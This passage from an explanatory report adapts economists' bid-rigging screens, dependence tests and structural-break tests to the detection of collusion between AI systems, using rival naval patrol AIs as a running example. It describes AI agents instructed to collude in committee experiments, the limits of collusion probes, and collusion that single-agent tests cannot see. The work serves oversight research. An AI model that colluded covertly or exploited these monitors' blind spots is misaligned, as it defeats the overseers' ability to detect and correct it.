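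### How classifiers combine the statistics

The early Swiss method used fixed cut-offs, flagging a tender if the coefficient of variation was below 6% and the relative distance was above 1. This rule would flag the rigged tender in the example and pass the honest one. A classifier instead learns its cut-offs from past cases that investigators have labelled collusive or competitive.

A common type is the random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the coefficient of variation is below some value. The computer builds each tree from a different random sample of the cases and considers only a few randomly selected statistics for each test. It then combines the trees' classifications by vote. Researchers typically train the forest on three-quarters of the tenders, test it on the rest and repeat this 100 times with different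 random splits.

Huber and Imhof (2019) tried this approach with two other types of classifier on 584 Swiss tenders. The normalised distance and the coefficient of variation were the most informative statistics. Harrington and Imhof report that the approach labelled 84% of the tenders correctly. At that error rate, the result for one tender means little, so they recommend looking for regions or groups of firms with a large share of flagged tenders.

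All the bidders in those rigged tenders belonged to the cartel, but an honest outsider's bid can hide the pattern. If a seventh firm bids 130 in the rigged tender above, the coefficient of variation rises from 3.3% to 8.5%, and the fixed rule no longer flags the tender.

To deal with this, Wallimann and colleagues calculate each statistic for every group of three or four bids in a tender, then give the classifier the lowest, highest, average and median values. The seven bids in the example form 35 groups of four, and the lowest coefficient of variation among them is 1.2%, the same as before the outsider joined. In the honest tender, the lowest value is 6.6%.

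Wallimann and colleagues tested the idea by adding simulated honest bids to the rigged Ticino tenders. With three added bids, the fixed rule did no better than chance. With five, a classifier that used whole tenders was right 76% of the time, and one that also used the groups was right 86%.

The gain was smaller in two real cartels that sometimes faced outsiders. Depending on the sample, accuracy was between 61% and 77% without the groups and between 67% and 84% with them. Accuracy fell as the share of honest bids grew, apparently because cartel members sometimes competed harder when outsiders took part. A simulation that adds honest bids to a fixed set of rigged ones cannot reproduce this reaction.

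### What happens when a classifier crosses a border

A classifier for AI systems would have to learn from cases unlike the one it judges, so research on cartels in different countries is relevant. In *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, Imhof and Wallimann (2021) calculated the typical coefficient of variation of bids within groups of three firms.

| Place | Colluding groups | Competing groups |
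|---|---|---|
| Okinawa, Japan | 1.06% | 3.19% |
| Switzerland | 3.38% | 6.80% |
| Turin, Italy | 10.13% | 30.73% |

The coefficient of variation for honest bids in Japan overlapped with that for rigged bids in Switzerland, and colluding firms in Turin had a higher coefficient than competing firms in Switzerland. So no single threshold could work in all three places. Collusion had a much more consistent effect, cutting the coefficient by a factor of two or three in each place. Imhof and Wallimann therefore advise authorities to look for a drop of that size instead of a particular level.

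Huber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing classifiers within and across the two countries. Within Okinawa, the classifiers were right 88% to 97% of the time. When trained in one country and tested in the other, a combination of six algorithms was right 82% to 87% of the time, but its accuracy on rigged and competitive tenders sometimes differed by about 20 percentage points. A random forest alone did far worse. When the researchers subtracted each country's average from its statistics, the combination's accuracy rose to between 85% and 90%, and the gap disappeared.

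A country's average is a useful baseline for this correction if the data contain both honest and rigged tenders. But if two AI systems have colluded since the first day of the log, subtracting their average removes the evidence.

In *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging*, Huber and Imhof (2021) trained an image-recognition network on plots of one firm's bids against those of its rivals, instead of choosing statistics in advance. The corner of the plot where both bids are low was almost empty for colluding firms but contained some points for honest ones. The network's accuracy was about 90% when it was trained and tested in the same country. Accuracy fell to 85–86% when it was trained on Japanese data and tested on Swiss data, and to 79% in the other direction.

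*Public procurement cartels* (2026), the largest comparison, covers 73 cartels in seven European countries and suggests that results from single cartels overstate accuracy. It reports accuracy of 70% to 84% for a random forest, compared with 97% for one trained and tested on a single cartel. A random split puts tenders from the same cartel in both the training and test data, so the classifier can succeed by learning patterns specific to that cartel.

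Classifiers are even harder to use on tenders where nobody knows whether the bidders colluded. Wallimann and Sticher (2023), in *On suspicious tracks*, trained classifiers on the Swiss cartels and applied them to 1,818 tenders from the Swiss Federal Railways. The classifiers flagged between 2.6% and 10.9% of the tenders, depending on the method and the threshold. They had mislabelled about 20% of the known cases, so even at the higher rate, most of the flagged tenders could be errors.

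### Why the market statistic fails for patrols

In the patrol example, A's honest patrols have a mean strength of 60 and a standard deviation of 12, so the coefficient of variation is 0.20. If A and B secretly agree to cut every patrol to a third of its normal strength, the mean falls to 20 and the standard deviation to 4. The coefficient of variation is still 0.20, so a screen that uses it would miss the drop in effort.

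In a price cartel, the standard deviation falls while the mean rises, so dividing the standard deviation by the mean strengthens the signal. This ratio can miss collusion in a contest, where both may fall together and leave it unchanged.

The simplest remedy is to check the mean and the standard deviation separately against an honest baseline. If the daily patrol values are independent and roughly normally distributed, about 95% of honest 200-day periods will have a standard deviation between 10.8 and 13.2. A value of 4 is far outside that range.

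Another option is to measure restraint, which is 100 minus the intensity. Restraint resembles a price because collusion raises it. In the example, its mean rises from 40 to 80 while its standard deviation falls from 12 to 4, so its coefficient of variation drops from 0.30 to 0.05. But the coefficient depends on where the scale ends. If the maximum intensity were 200, the same patrols would give coefficients of 0.09 and 0.02, so it is safer to check the mean and standard deviation separately.

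The overseers of a patrol system should look for low effort with little variation, much as the Louisville researchers looked for stations with high prices and little variation. Little variation alone could be innocent, since a system ordered to keep every ship at sea would choose 100 every day and have a standard deviation of zero.

A screen for unusually low coefficients of variation can miss a truce with occasional lapses. If A patrols at exactly 20 on 190 days and at 60 on the other ten, its coefficient of variation is 0.40, twice the honest value. Skewness would reveal the pattern, because it is about 4 here and close to zero for bell-shaped honest patrols.

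The two distance statistics do not suit a contest between two systems, because they require at least three bids for the same contract. The subgroup method is easier to adapt. A and B might share twenty sea sectors and collude in only three, which would barely change the totals for the whole fleet. The overseers could calculate the mean and standard deviation for each sector and for small groups of neighbouring sectors. They would need to do the same for honest practice runs, because the lowest of many values is low even without collusion. In the Swiss tenders, the average coefficient of variation for honest bids was 10.1%, but the average of the lowest value in each tender was 6.2%.

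### Steady systems that are not colluding

A patrol system may also be steady because its developers configured it that way. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much randomness there is. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If conditions at sea barely change, an honest system with this setting might choose almost the same patrol every day. Steadiness was not a reliable sign of collusion in the simulated markets either, where one of the steadiest pairs of sellers was also one of the more competitive.

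The variation in A's honest patrols can be split into two parts. Suppose changes in weather, fuel and threats produce a standard deviation of 9.6, and randomness produces one of 7.2. If the two are independent, their variances add, so the total standard deviation is 12.

| System | Variation from conditions | Variation from randomness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, normal settings | 9.6 | 7.2 | 12 |
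| Honest, no randomness | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Keeps a truce whatever the conditions | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

The last two systems both total 9.6, although one reacts fully to events and the other ignores them. That total is below the honest range of 10.8 to 13.2, so a screen set up with the normal settings would wrongly flag the honest system without randomness. The log should therefore record the temperature, and the baseline should come from practice runs at the same temperature.

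A better measure is how strongly the patrols respond to conditions. The auditor can combine weather, fuel and threats into a daily index and estimate how much A's patrols change with it. With 200 days of data and the normal settings, the estimate for an honest A would usually be within about 1 of the true 9.6. Removing the randomness would not change the response, but a truce that ignored conditions would bring it close to zero. The perch prices likewise followed costs loosely during the cartel and closely after it.

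### Learning from collusion that researchers staged

The Swiss classifiers learned from cartels that investigators had exposed. No comparable set of exposed cases exists for AI systems that serve hostile sides, so developers would probably have to train a classifier on simulated collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* shows how such training can produce high scores that mean very little.

In the main experiment, committees of three to eight AI agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. In 1,000 of the discussions, some agents had secret instructions to push the option the evidence did not support. The researchers measured detectors by their AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen collusive case higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

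A rule that flagged any committee in which someone voted for the wrong option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. The high score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had counted collusion as successful only if every colluder voted for that option. Two language models that judged the conversations also did much worse before the vote, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.97 after it.

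A patrol classifier could easily have the same problem. If developers label a simulated contest collusive whenever both sides patrol lightly, a classifier that measures patrol levels will score almost perfectly without learning anything about collusion. The labels have to come from something else, such as a record of whether the systems made an agreement. The test should include agreements that failed and check how early the classifier can detect the ones that succeeded.

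An overseer who audits a finished log may still be able to use the moves to detect collusion, but only if honest systems seldom make the same ones. In a second experiment, agents reviewed computer code, and honest groups also sometimes approved flawed changes. The voting rule still had an AUROC of 0.98, but it caught only 15% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Patrols are more like this experiment, since honest systems have many reasons to stay in port.

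The instructions also caused misleading scores. The researchers tested probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. A published type of probe scored only 0.46 at telling real colluders from the agents that refused their instructions. Its designers had trained it only on colluders with instructions and honest agents without any, so it had learned to recognise the instructions.

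Crude features can separate staged collusion from honest play. A simple model that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size scored 0.883 at telling colluders from ordinary honest agents, but 0.542 at telling them from agents that had refused. Similarly, if a secret channel in a patrol simulation delayed A's moves by a second, a classifier could learn the delay instead of the restraint.

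Studies of real cartels have a similar problem. Okinawa changed its tendering rules in January 2006, shortly before the authority punished the cartel, and the usual number of firms invited to bid for the largest contracts rose from 14 to 21. Huber and colleagues tested one model that, unlike their others, used the number of bids as a predictor, so it could partly separate the cartel years from the later ones without detecting collusion.

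A detector trained only on honest behaviour needs no labelled examples of collusion, but because it flags anything unusual, it will also flag honest systems that behave unusually. In the committee experiment, one such detector flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of agents that had refused to collude and 76% of agents that were coordinating for an honest purpose.

The training cases for a patrol classifier would therefore need to include more than rivals that face the same weather. They should include simulated contests in which the systems receive a truce offer and reject it, and others in which they are free to accept or reject it. Developers should also test the classifier on scenarios and base models absent from its training data. They should check its threshold in each new setting, because a threshold that gave 1% false alarms in one of the two experiments gave 2.5% or 4% in the other.

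A classifier trained on staged collusion may not recognise collusion that systems develop on their own. The researchers' best probe did no better than chance on another team's records of agents that had begun to collude openly without being instructed to. A classifier that counted words scored 0.89 because those agents had discussed their collusion in plain language.

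## Tests for dependence between rivals' moves

A dependence test checks for a link between two rivals' moves that public information does not explain. Honest rivals often move together because they see the same things. Once an auditor has accounted for everything both sides could see, honest rivals' residuals should reflect only private information and chance, so one rival's residuals should not help predict the other's.

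### From patrols to a p-value

The auditor starts with a regression, a formula that predicts A's patrol intensity from public information. It might look like this:

intensity = b₀ + b₁ × wave height + b₂ × fuel price + b₃ × ships under repair + residual

A computer picks the values of b₀ to b₃ that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. The auditor fits a separate regression for B, pairs the two residuals for each day and calculates their correlation, r. The value of r is close to 1 if A and B tend to exceed their predictions on the same days, close to −1 if one tends to exceed its prediction when the other falls short, and close to 0 if the residuals are unrelated.

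Even independent rivals will have a correlation slightly above or below zero by chance. A standard formula, the Fisher transformation, turns a correlation over n days into a score:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] × √(n − 3)

For independent rivals, this score lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. If the residuals of A and B have a correlation of 0.20 over 200 days, the first part of the formula is 0.203 and the square root is 14.04, so z is about 2.85. Independent rivals would produce a score at least this far from zero only about 0.4% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.004.

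This is fairly strong evidence of a link if A and B are the only pair under examination. But if the overseers monitor ten systems, they have 45 pairs to test. With a 5% false-positive rate for each pair, they would flag at least one honest pair about 90% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so a pair needs a p-value below 0.0011 to count as significant. That requires a correlation of about 0.23, which A and B don't reach. They would still fall short if the systems were split into two sides of five and the overseers tested only the 25 pairs of opponents.

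The correction makes real collusion harder to detect. If the true correlation is 0.20, a test of one pair over 200 days detects it about 81% of the time, but only about 34% of the time after correcting for 45 pairs. The overseers would need roughly 410 days of data to detect it 80% of the time with the correction. If they suspected A and B before looking at the data, they could test that pair alone and avoid the correction.

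A more serious problem is public information that the auditor leaves out. In the earlier example, changing conditions contributed a standard deviation of 9.6 to A's honest patrols, and randomness contributed 7.2. If B faces the same conditions and reacts in the same way, their patrols have a correlation of 0.64 without any collusion. A perfect model of the conditions would leave the residuals uncorrelated, but a model that explained 90% of the variance due to conditions would leave a correlation of 0.15, which is enough to flag an honest pair over 200 days.

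### Whether losing bids follow costs

The same reasoning can expose a cartel through its losing bids. In *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, Porter and Zona (1993) studied auctions for state highway contracts in which several cartel members bid on most jobs, one seriously and the others with cover bids.

The test compares two models, one predicting which firm will bid lowest and the other predicting the order of all the bids. If firms bid honestly, the same costs should determine both the lowest bidder and the order. A firm with low costs for a job is more likely to win it, and if it loses, it is more likely to come second than last. A cartel, however, has no reason to put its cover bids in order of cost.

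Porter and Zona could compare bids from inside and outside the cartel because some firms had stayed out of it. The outside firms' bids, and the order of those bids, followed the firms' costs, but the order of the cartel's higher bids did not follow costs.

Some patrols may be only for show, like sham losing bids in a rigged auction. Suppose A and B agreed to leave one strait unguarded and kept up patrols elsewhere to look busy. Those patrols might respond less to weather and threats than honest patrols do. To test for this, the overseers would need an honest fleet, or honest practice runs, for comparison.

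### Conditional independence and exchangeability

In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) derive conditions that bids must satisfy if firms compete and each knows only its own costs. Two of these conditions became standard tests for collusion.

Conditional independence means that the firms' bids are unrelated once the auditor has accounted for all public information about costs. The residual correlation described above tests this condition. Exchangeability means that firms' bids depend only on costs, not on who the firms are. If two firms swapped locations and workloads, they should also swap bidding patterns. Colluding firms may violate this condition because they bid less aggressively against each other than against outsiders.

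Bajari and Ye tested both conditions on the highway-repair bids mentioned earlier. Their main analysis covered 450 bids, made between 1994 and 1998, for 138 contracts for seal coating, a cheap treatment that extends the life of a road. Their regression predicted the ratio of each bid to an engineer's estimate of the job's value. Besides distances and workload, it included each firm's experience in the state and its rivals' spare capacity, and it allowed for differences between contracts and between the 11 largest firms. The results made economic sense. For example, a fully booked firm bid more than an idle one, by about 17% of the engineer's estimate.

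Of the 23 pairs of firms that had bid against each other at least four times, four failed the independence test at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one failure. The clearest failure was between the market's largest firm and a competitor it had bid against on 67 contracts. Their residuals had a correlation of −0.52 (z = −4.7). A negative correlation fits cover bidding, because one firm bids high to lose when the other bids low to win.

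Bajari and Ye set aside the other three failures because those firms seldom bid against each other and worked in different parts of the market. One of these pairs, the largest firm and another competitor, deserves more suspicion than they gave it. The two firms had a correlation of −0.74 over 15 contracts, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 23 pairs. The authorities had also punished the owners of both firms for rigging bids together in the 1980s.

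To test exchangeability, Bajari and Ye first fitted a model in which each large firm could respond differently to distance, workload and rivals. They then required two firms to have the same responses and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Only one pair failed the test (p = 0.004): the largest firm and a third competitor whose owner had also taken part in the earlier bid rigging. This result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the 23 pairs tested.

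The tests also exposed a mistake in Bajari and Ye's model. It at first left out each firm's experience in the state, and many pairs of firms failed. When Bajari and Ye described the pattern to contractors, the contractors immediately pointed out that familiarity with state rules affects costs, but they could not explain the two failures that the researchers considered most suspicious.

Even so, the final analysis favoured competition. Bajari and Ye asked two veteran owners in the industry what profit margins were plausible, then calculated the margins implied by competition and by collusion. The margins under collusion were far above what the owners considered plausible, so the probability of competition was close to 1.

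In a contest, exchangeability would mean that A opposes equally threatening rivals equally hard. If A faces five navies and responds more gently to B than to others of the same strength, the overseers should look for a reason, which may be innocent, such as an order to avoid provoking B. If A has only one rival, the overseers could compare A's moves against that rival with its moves against simulated opponents.

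These comparisons work only if conditions change. Bajari and Ye prove that if the observable conditions never vary, honest bidding and a cartel of some of the firms can explain the same bids equally well. An auditor would therefore learn little from a log kept during calm seas and steady orders, however many days it covered.

### A known cartel that mostly passed

A cartel can satisfy both conditions. Bajari and Ye give the example of firms that calculate their honest bids and then all add 10%. Every bid is too high, but each still reflects the firm's own costs, and the private part of one bid does not help predict the private part of another.

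Something similar may have happened in the Ticino road-building cartel. *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels* (Imhof, 2017) applied both tests to bids from the cartel period. Although every pair of firms was colluding, 89% of the pairs passed the independence test and 68% passed the exchangeability test. Bids rose with distance and workload, as they would under competition.

The cartel's rules probably explain much of this. Each firm had to calculate a real bid before the weekly meeting, and it inflated that bid if it was lower than the price agreed for the winner. The written rules also required firms to be able to justify every item in a cover bid. The submitted bids therefore kept much of the information in the firms' honest calculations.

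The independence test did better when Imhof used only contracts that one member of the pair had won with a cover bid from the other, with 69% of these pairs failing. This result may overstate the test's power, because choosing contracts by their winner can create a link even between honest firms. If one of the two firms must have submitted the lowest bid, a high bid from one means that the other bid low. The 69% figure would be reliable only if honest pairs chosen in the same way passed the test.

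A dependence test could miss a truce at sea for the same reason it could miss a 10% markup. If A and B each work out an honest patrol and then cut it to a third, their residuals shrink but remain unrelated. A test of average patrol intensity would catch this easily. A dependence test is most useful when the systems coordinate the timing or location of their moves.

### Honest opponents react to each other

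Bidders in a sealed tender do not see each other's bids until the contest is over, but a naval system constantly monitors its rival and adjusts even when the two are not colluding. Some relation between A's patrols and B's is therefore expected when both systems are working properly.

Suppose two rival systems set their patrol levels at dawn each day, before either can see the other's choice. Each aims to deviate from its own average by half its own deviation from the day before plus 0.3 times its rival's. If A was 10 above its average yesterday and B was 20 above, A aims for 5 + 6 = 11 above its average today, with some random variation. Over a long period, their same-day patrol levels would have a correlation of 0.45, even if they faced no common weather and never colluded. Adding both systems' patrol levels from the previous day to each regression would reduce the correlation of the residuals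 to zero.

An auditor who wants to test for dependence on the same day should therefore account for:

- both sides' earlier moves, going back as far as either system takes them into account
- the weather, news and other public information available when each system committed
- each side's standing orders, since both governments may order restraint during the same summit
- what each side's sensors had detected, because two radars can track the same smugglers without any contact between the navies.

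The auditor should not condition on anything that happened after the systems moved. Suppose collisions are common when the two fleets together have many ships at sea. On days with a collision, a light patrol by A would then usually mean a heavy patrol by B. An auditor who studied only those days would find a negative correlation between the patrols of honest rivals, similar to the one that choosing contracts by their winner could create.

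An experiment with language models shows how much the result depends on what the auditor includes in the regression. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) created 60 bidding agents by giving each of 20 models three different prompts. The agents bid in 200 rounds of a simulated auction at each of several temperatures, without exchanging messages. Six features of each order, such as its size and urgency, could affect the bids. The researchers calculated the average correlation of residuals using three regressions of increasing detail. These are the results at a temperature of 0.3.

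| What the regression included | Two agents on the same model | Two agents on different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the six features | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| All six features | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| All six, with squares and combinations | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

The apparent link between agents on different models disappeared when the regression included all the features, but about half of the link between agents on the same model remained even under the most detailed regression. A correlation of 0.053 would rarely be significant over 200 rounds, but over about 1,400 rounds the test would flag such a pair roughly half the time. With a long log, overseers could therefore suspect two systems of collusion merely because they share a base model.

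Accounting for past moves also removes most of the evidence of a tacit truce, because the rivals coordinate by responding to those moves. If A and B move simultaneously and their residuals are still correlated, the likely explanations are a hidden channel, a plan they agreed on earlier or a common cause the auditor missed. To find tacit coordination, the auditor has to examine how each system reacts to the other's previous moves. If B sees A's patrol before choosing its own, a link between the two patrols belongs in that analysis, even though both have the same date.

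### Reactions to the previous move

If a truce depends on punishment, B must act differently after A breaks it. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) works out how large this difference must be in a class of two-player games. It measures the difference as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each move. For example, B might choose a light, medium or heavy patrol with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% after a quiet day, but 20%, 30% and 50% after a heavy patrol by A. The distance is half of 0.3 + 0 + 0.3, or 0.3.

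The minimum distance is

(1 − δ) × L / R

Here δ is the weight that a player gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's, L is the total future payoff that a cheater loses through punishment, and R is the gap between the best and worst payoffs in one round. The distance has a minimum because a small change in B's probabilities can change A's expected payoff in each round only slightly, and those small losses cannot add up to a serious punishment. If δ is 0.9, L is 20 and payoffs range from 0 to 10, the distance must be at least 0.1 × 20 / 10 = 0.2.

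An auditor can look for such a shift by sorting B's patrols according to what A did the day before. Weather and other conditions must be similar in the two groups, or the auditor must adjust for them. If B's behaviour hardly changes, the threat of punishment cannot be sustaining the truce. The test requires a record that includes some days on which A broke the supposed truce.

An honest B may also respond to a heavier patrol, so the overseers need to know how large a shift is normal. As in Denamganaï's test for coded messages, they could give the same public history to a fresh copy of B's model, without B's private instructions or memory, and measure how much its choices shift. If B's shift is 0.30 and the copy's is 0.28, B's reaction is probably normal for that model. A shift of only 0.05 in the copy would suggest that something in B's private instructions or memory makes it retaliate.

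Small samples can produce a large difference by chance. In the patrol example, with only 20 days after a quiet patrol and 20 after a heavy one, the two groups will typically differ by about 0.17 even if B never changes its behaviour. Denamganaï corrects for this by sampling each agent's replies to the same message twice and subtracting the difference expected from chance. The overseers cannot sample the same day twice, but they could estimate the chance difference by randomly splitting B's patrols after quiet days into halves and comparing the halves.

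### Moves that are categories

Correlation works for patrol intensity, which is a number. If each system instead chooses a sector to patrol, the auditor can use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one side's move reduces uncertainty about the other's:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

The sum covers every combination of moves. In each term, p(a, b) is how often moves a and b occur together, and p(a) × p(b) is how often they would occur together if they were independent. The result is in bits and is zero if the moves are independent.

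Suppose A and B each patrol the north on half of all days and the south on the other half. If they chose independently, they would choose the same sector half the time. Instead, they choose different sectors on 80% of days. The two combinations with different sectors each have a probability of 0.4, and the two with the same sector each have a probability of 0.1. The mutual information between their choices is 0.28 bits, compared with a maximum of 1 bit when each has two equally likely options.

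Mutual information can also detect links that correlation misses. Suppose A chooses low, medium and high patrols equally often, and B patrols heavily when A's patrol is low or high and lightly when it is medium. The correlation between their patrol levels is zero, but A's move determines B's, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) used this measure to look for players who secretly cooperated against others. It detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The researchers then extended the method to poker, where players act in turn and cannot see each other's cards, and found it effective there too.

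Rock-paper-scissors is an especially favourable test because good players choose at random, so honest moves should be almost independent. Patrols are probably closer to poker, where an honest player may fold because someone else has just raised. Denamganaï also warns that detectors of this kind can flag exchanges without collusion.

As with correlation, the auditor must account for public conditions and past moves. The auditor can calculate the mutual information separately for stormy days, calm days and so on, then take a weighted average, but this quickly divides the log into groups too small to be useful.

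Small samples are a particular problem because estimated mutual information is never negative, so for honest, independent systems, chance can only raise the estimate above the true value of zero. Over 200 days, the estimate for such systems would average about 0.004 bits with two sectors and roughly 0.3 bits with ten. The ten-sector average is about the same as the estimate for the systems that avoided each other on 80% of days.

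A permutation test compares the mutual information between A's and B's moves with the values from shuffled versions of the same log. The auditor keeps A's moves in order, shuffles B's among days with similar conditions and recalculates the mutual information, perhaps 1,000 times. If only three shuffles match or exceed the original value, the p-value is about 0.004. But shuffling single days breaks up patterns that last several days, which can make a pair that isn't colluding look suspicious. Shuffling B's moves in blocks of several days preserves more of those patterns.

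### When each system's own record looks honest

In the example with two sectors, A patrols the north on half of all days and the south on the other half. If A's choices also look random from day to day, nothing in its own record is suspicious, and the same is true of B. Only a comparison of the two records reveals the collusion, because the fleets meet on 20% of days instead of the 50% expected from independent choices.

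In July 2026, Xu and colleagues proved that no test that reads only one agent's history can detect collusion if the probability distribution of that entire history is the same as under honest play and only the dependence between the agents' moves changes. The test's power then equals its false-positive rate, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest agents will also flag 5% of colluding ones.

A test is a rule that turns a record into a verdict. If honest and colluding agents are equally likely to produce any given record, the test is equally likely to return any given verdict for either. A longer log or a more sophisticated test of one agent therefore cannot distinguish them.

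Such collusion can still cause substantial harm. Suppose two bidders in an auction each choose bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the higher bid wins. If they bid independently, the seller receives 0.67 on average. If their bids always match, the seller receives 0.50 on average, even though each bidder's own bids have the same distribution as before.

Xu and colleagues checked the result in simulated markets with eight bidders, two of whom colluded. Six statistics calculated from one bidder's residuals barely distinguished collusive markets from honest ones over as many as 10,000 rounds, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55. A combined test of one bidder caught only 2% of colluders after 20,000 rounds, even when the two colluders' residuals were perfectly linked. On the same data, a test that compared the residuals of pairs of bidders had 100% power.

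The theorem applies only if each agent's whole history, including the relation between one round and the next, has the distribution it would have under honest play. A persistent link between the agents can leave a trace in each agent's record. In one simulation with such a link, each bidder's successive residuals had a correlation of 0.40, which a test of that bidder alone could detect. The theorem also does not apply to a truce that lowers A's average patrol or makes its patrols steadier.

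Xu and colleagues argue that the published methods for detecting algorithmic collusion miss this conduct because they test whether prices are too high. That criticism does not apply to the Swiss screens, which measure the spread of several firms' bids for the same contract and so already use information about how the bids relate to one another. If rivals' bids rise and fall together, that spread should shrink.

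Pairwise tests can detect collusion that does not show in a single system's record, but they need a threshold that allows for some dependence, because even honest rivals' moves are rarely perfectly independent. Xu and colleagues found that regret audits, which check whether a system could have done better by changing its own moves, can also miss this kind of collusion, so they are not a simple substitute for pairwise tests.

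By the theorem, neither navy's government can rule out collusion by studying only its own system's log. If A's government tracked B by radar, and measurement errors accounted for half the variance in B's measured residuals, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.14. Over 200 days, z would fall from 2.85 to 2.0, and A's government would need about 400 days of radar data to get as much evidence as 200 days of B's log would provide.

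## Tests for a change in behaviour, observed or provoked

A structural-break test checks whether the process that generated a record changed at some point. It can work on one system's log, so A's government could run it without the radar data that a dependence test needs. An auditor can look for a change that has already happened, or can cause one by altering a system's inputs or replacing the system.

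### A break at a known date

In the simplest case, the auditor knows in advance when a change might have happened, for example at a summit. The auditor compares the average patrol, or the average residual, before and after that date:

z = (mean after − mean before) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s is the standard deviation, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of days before and after. Suppose A's average falls from 60 in the 100 days before a summit to 55.5 in the 100 days after. If s is 12, z is −2.65. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a score this far from zero about 0.8% of the time.

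A truce could also change how A responds to conditions without changing its average. To check for this, the auditor fits one regression to the whole log, then a separate regression to each period, and measures how much better the separate regressions fit:

F = [(R − R₁ − R₂) / m] / [(R₁ + R₂) / (n − 2m)]

R is the sum of the squared residuals from the single regression, R₁ and R₂ are the sums for the two periods, m is the number of coefficients and n is the number of days. The earlier regression had four coefficients. If R is 11,000 over 200 days and R₁ and R₂ add up to 10,000, F is 4.8, well above 2.42, which F would exceed 5% of the time if the system had not changed.

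These thresholds hold only if the date comes from outside the log. An auditor who picks a date because the patrols seem to drop there has already searched the data.

### Searching for an unknown date

An auditor who doesn't know when a truce began can test every possible date and keep the largest score, but testing more dates makes a large score more likely to occur by chance. If the auditor tries every date in the middle 70% of a 200-day log and uses the usual cut-off of 1.96, an honest system will fail about a third of the time. Reducing that to 5% requires a cut-off of nearly 3. The drop from 60 to 55.5 would therefore count as significant if the auditor had chosen the date of the summit in advance, but not if the auditor had found it by searching.

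Crede (2015), in *A structural break cartel screen for dating and detecting collusion*, built a screen for markets where nobody knows whether or when a cartel formed. It starts with an equation for monthly price changes:

ΔPₜ = α₁ΔCₜ + α₂ΔDₜ + α₃ΔSₜ + εₜ

Here Δ means the change since the previous month, P is the price, C is costs, D is demand, S is market structure, and ε is the part that the equation does not explain. Under the null hypothesis, the α coefficients stay the same throughout. A cartel should change them whether it raises prices suddenly, holds prices steady or passes on costs differently, so the auditor does not have to guess which of these it did.

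Crede used three tests of stability. The first adds up the residuals from the start of the record, and the second does so within a moving window. The third re-estimates the coefficients in each window and compares them with those for the whole record.

Crede applied the tests to pasta prices from 2003 to 2012 in three countries where the price of durum wheat had risen sharply. Pasta makers had formed cartels in Italy and Spain but not in France. Crede tried four window widths for each moving-window test, which made nine tests per country.

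| | Italy | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | October 2006 to March 2008 | About three months in 2007 | None |
| p-value, running sum | Below 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.755 |
| p-values, moving sum | 0.010 | 0.014 to 0.052 | 0.043 to 0.151 |
| p-values, moving estimates | 0.010 to 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.034 to 0.276 |

Most of the tests found breaks in Italy and Spain but not in France. Two of the nine French tests gave false alarms at the 5% level, both with narrow windows. Crede therefore relied on the majority result, although the nine tests are not independent because they use the same data.

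The French result depended on the cost data. French prices rose by around 30% without a cartel, and the moving-window tests wrongly found a break when Crede left costs and demand out of the equation. An auditor who ignored the weather could likewise wrongly find a break when a fleet stayed in port during a stormy month.

### Putting a date on the break

Crede dated the breaks with an algorithm that divides the record into segments and picks the dates that minimise the sum of squared residuals. More segments always fit better, so a penalty for each extra one limits the number kept.

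For Italy, the algorithm found breaks in June 2007 and May 2008, close to when the cartel first visibly affected prices and when prices collapsed. It found a third break in early 2009, which Crede attributes to tacit collusion after the cartel ended. The Spanish cartel was too short to date reliably. The algorithm put its start in March, April or July 2007, depending on the minimum segment length Crede set, which was never less than about eight months.

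Errors in dating also distort estimates of the harm a cartel did. Boswijk, Bun and Schinkel (2016) show in *Cartel Dating* that misdating a cartel's effects tends to make the competitive price look too high and the overcharge too small, because collusive months are counted in the competitive benchmark. If 20 of A's 100 supposedly honest days belonged to a truce with an average patrol of 48, the honest average would appear to be 57.6 instead of 60, and the later fall to 48 would look like a drop of 9.6 instead of 12.

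Crede points out that the June 2007 break came nine months before the Italian authority detected the cartel. But the tests used data up to 2012, so they don't show that an auditor working in June 2007 would have noticed anything.

### A running alarm for the patrols

An overseer who wants to catch a truce while it is under way can use a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Quality-control engineers use this method to notice when a manufacturing process drifts. JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives a version for detecting a fall that amounts to

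Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

The sum S starts at zero, and zₜ is the day's residual divided by its standard deviation. The constant k is usually half the shift the overseer wants to detect, so it is 0.5 for a fall of one standard deviation. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h.

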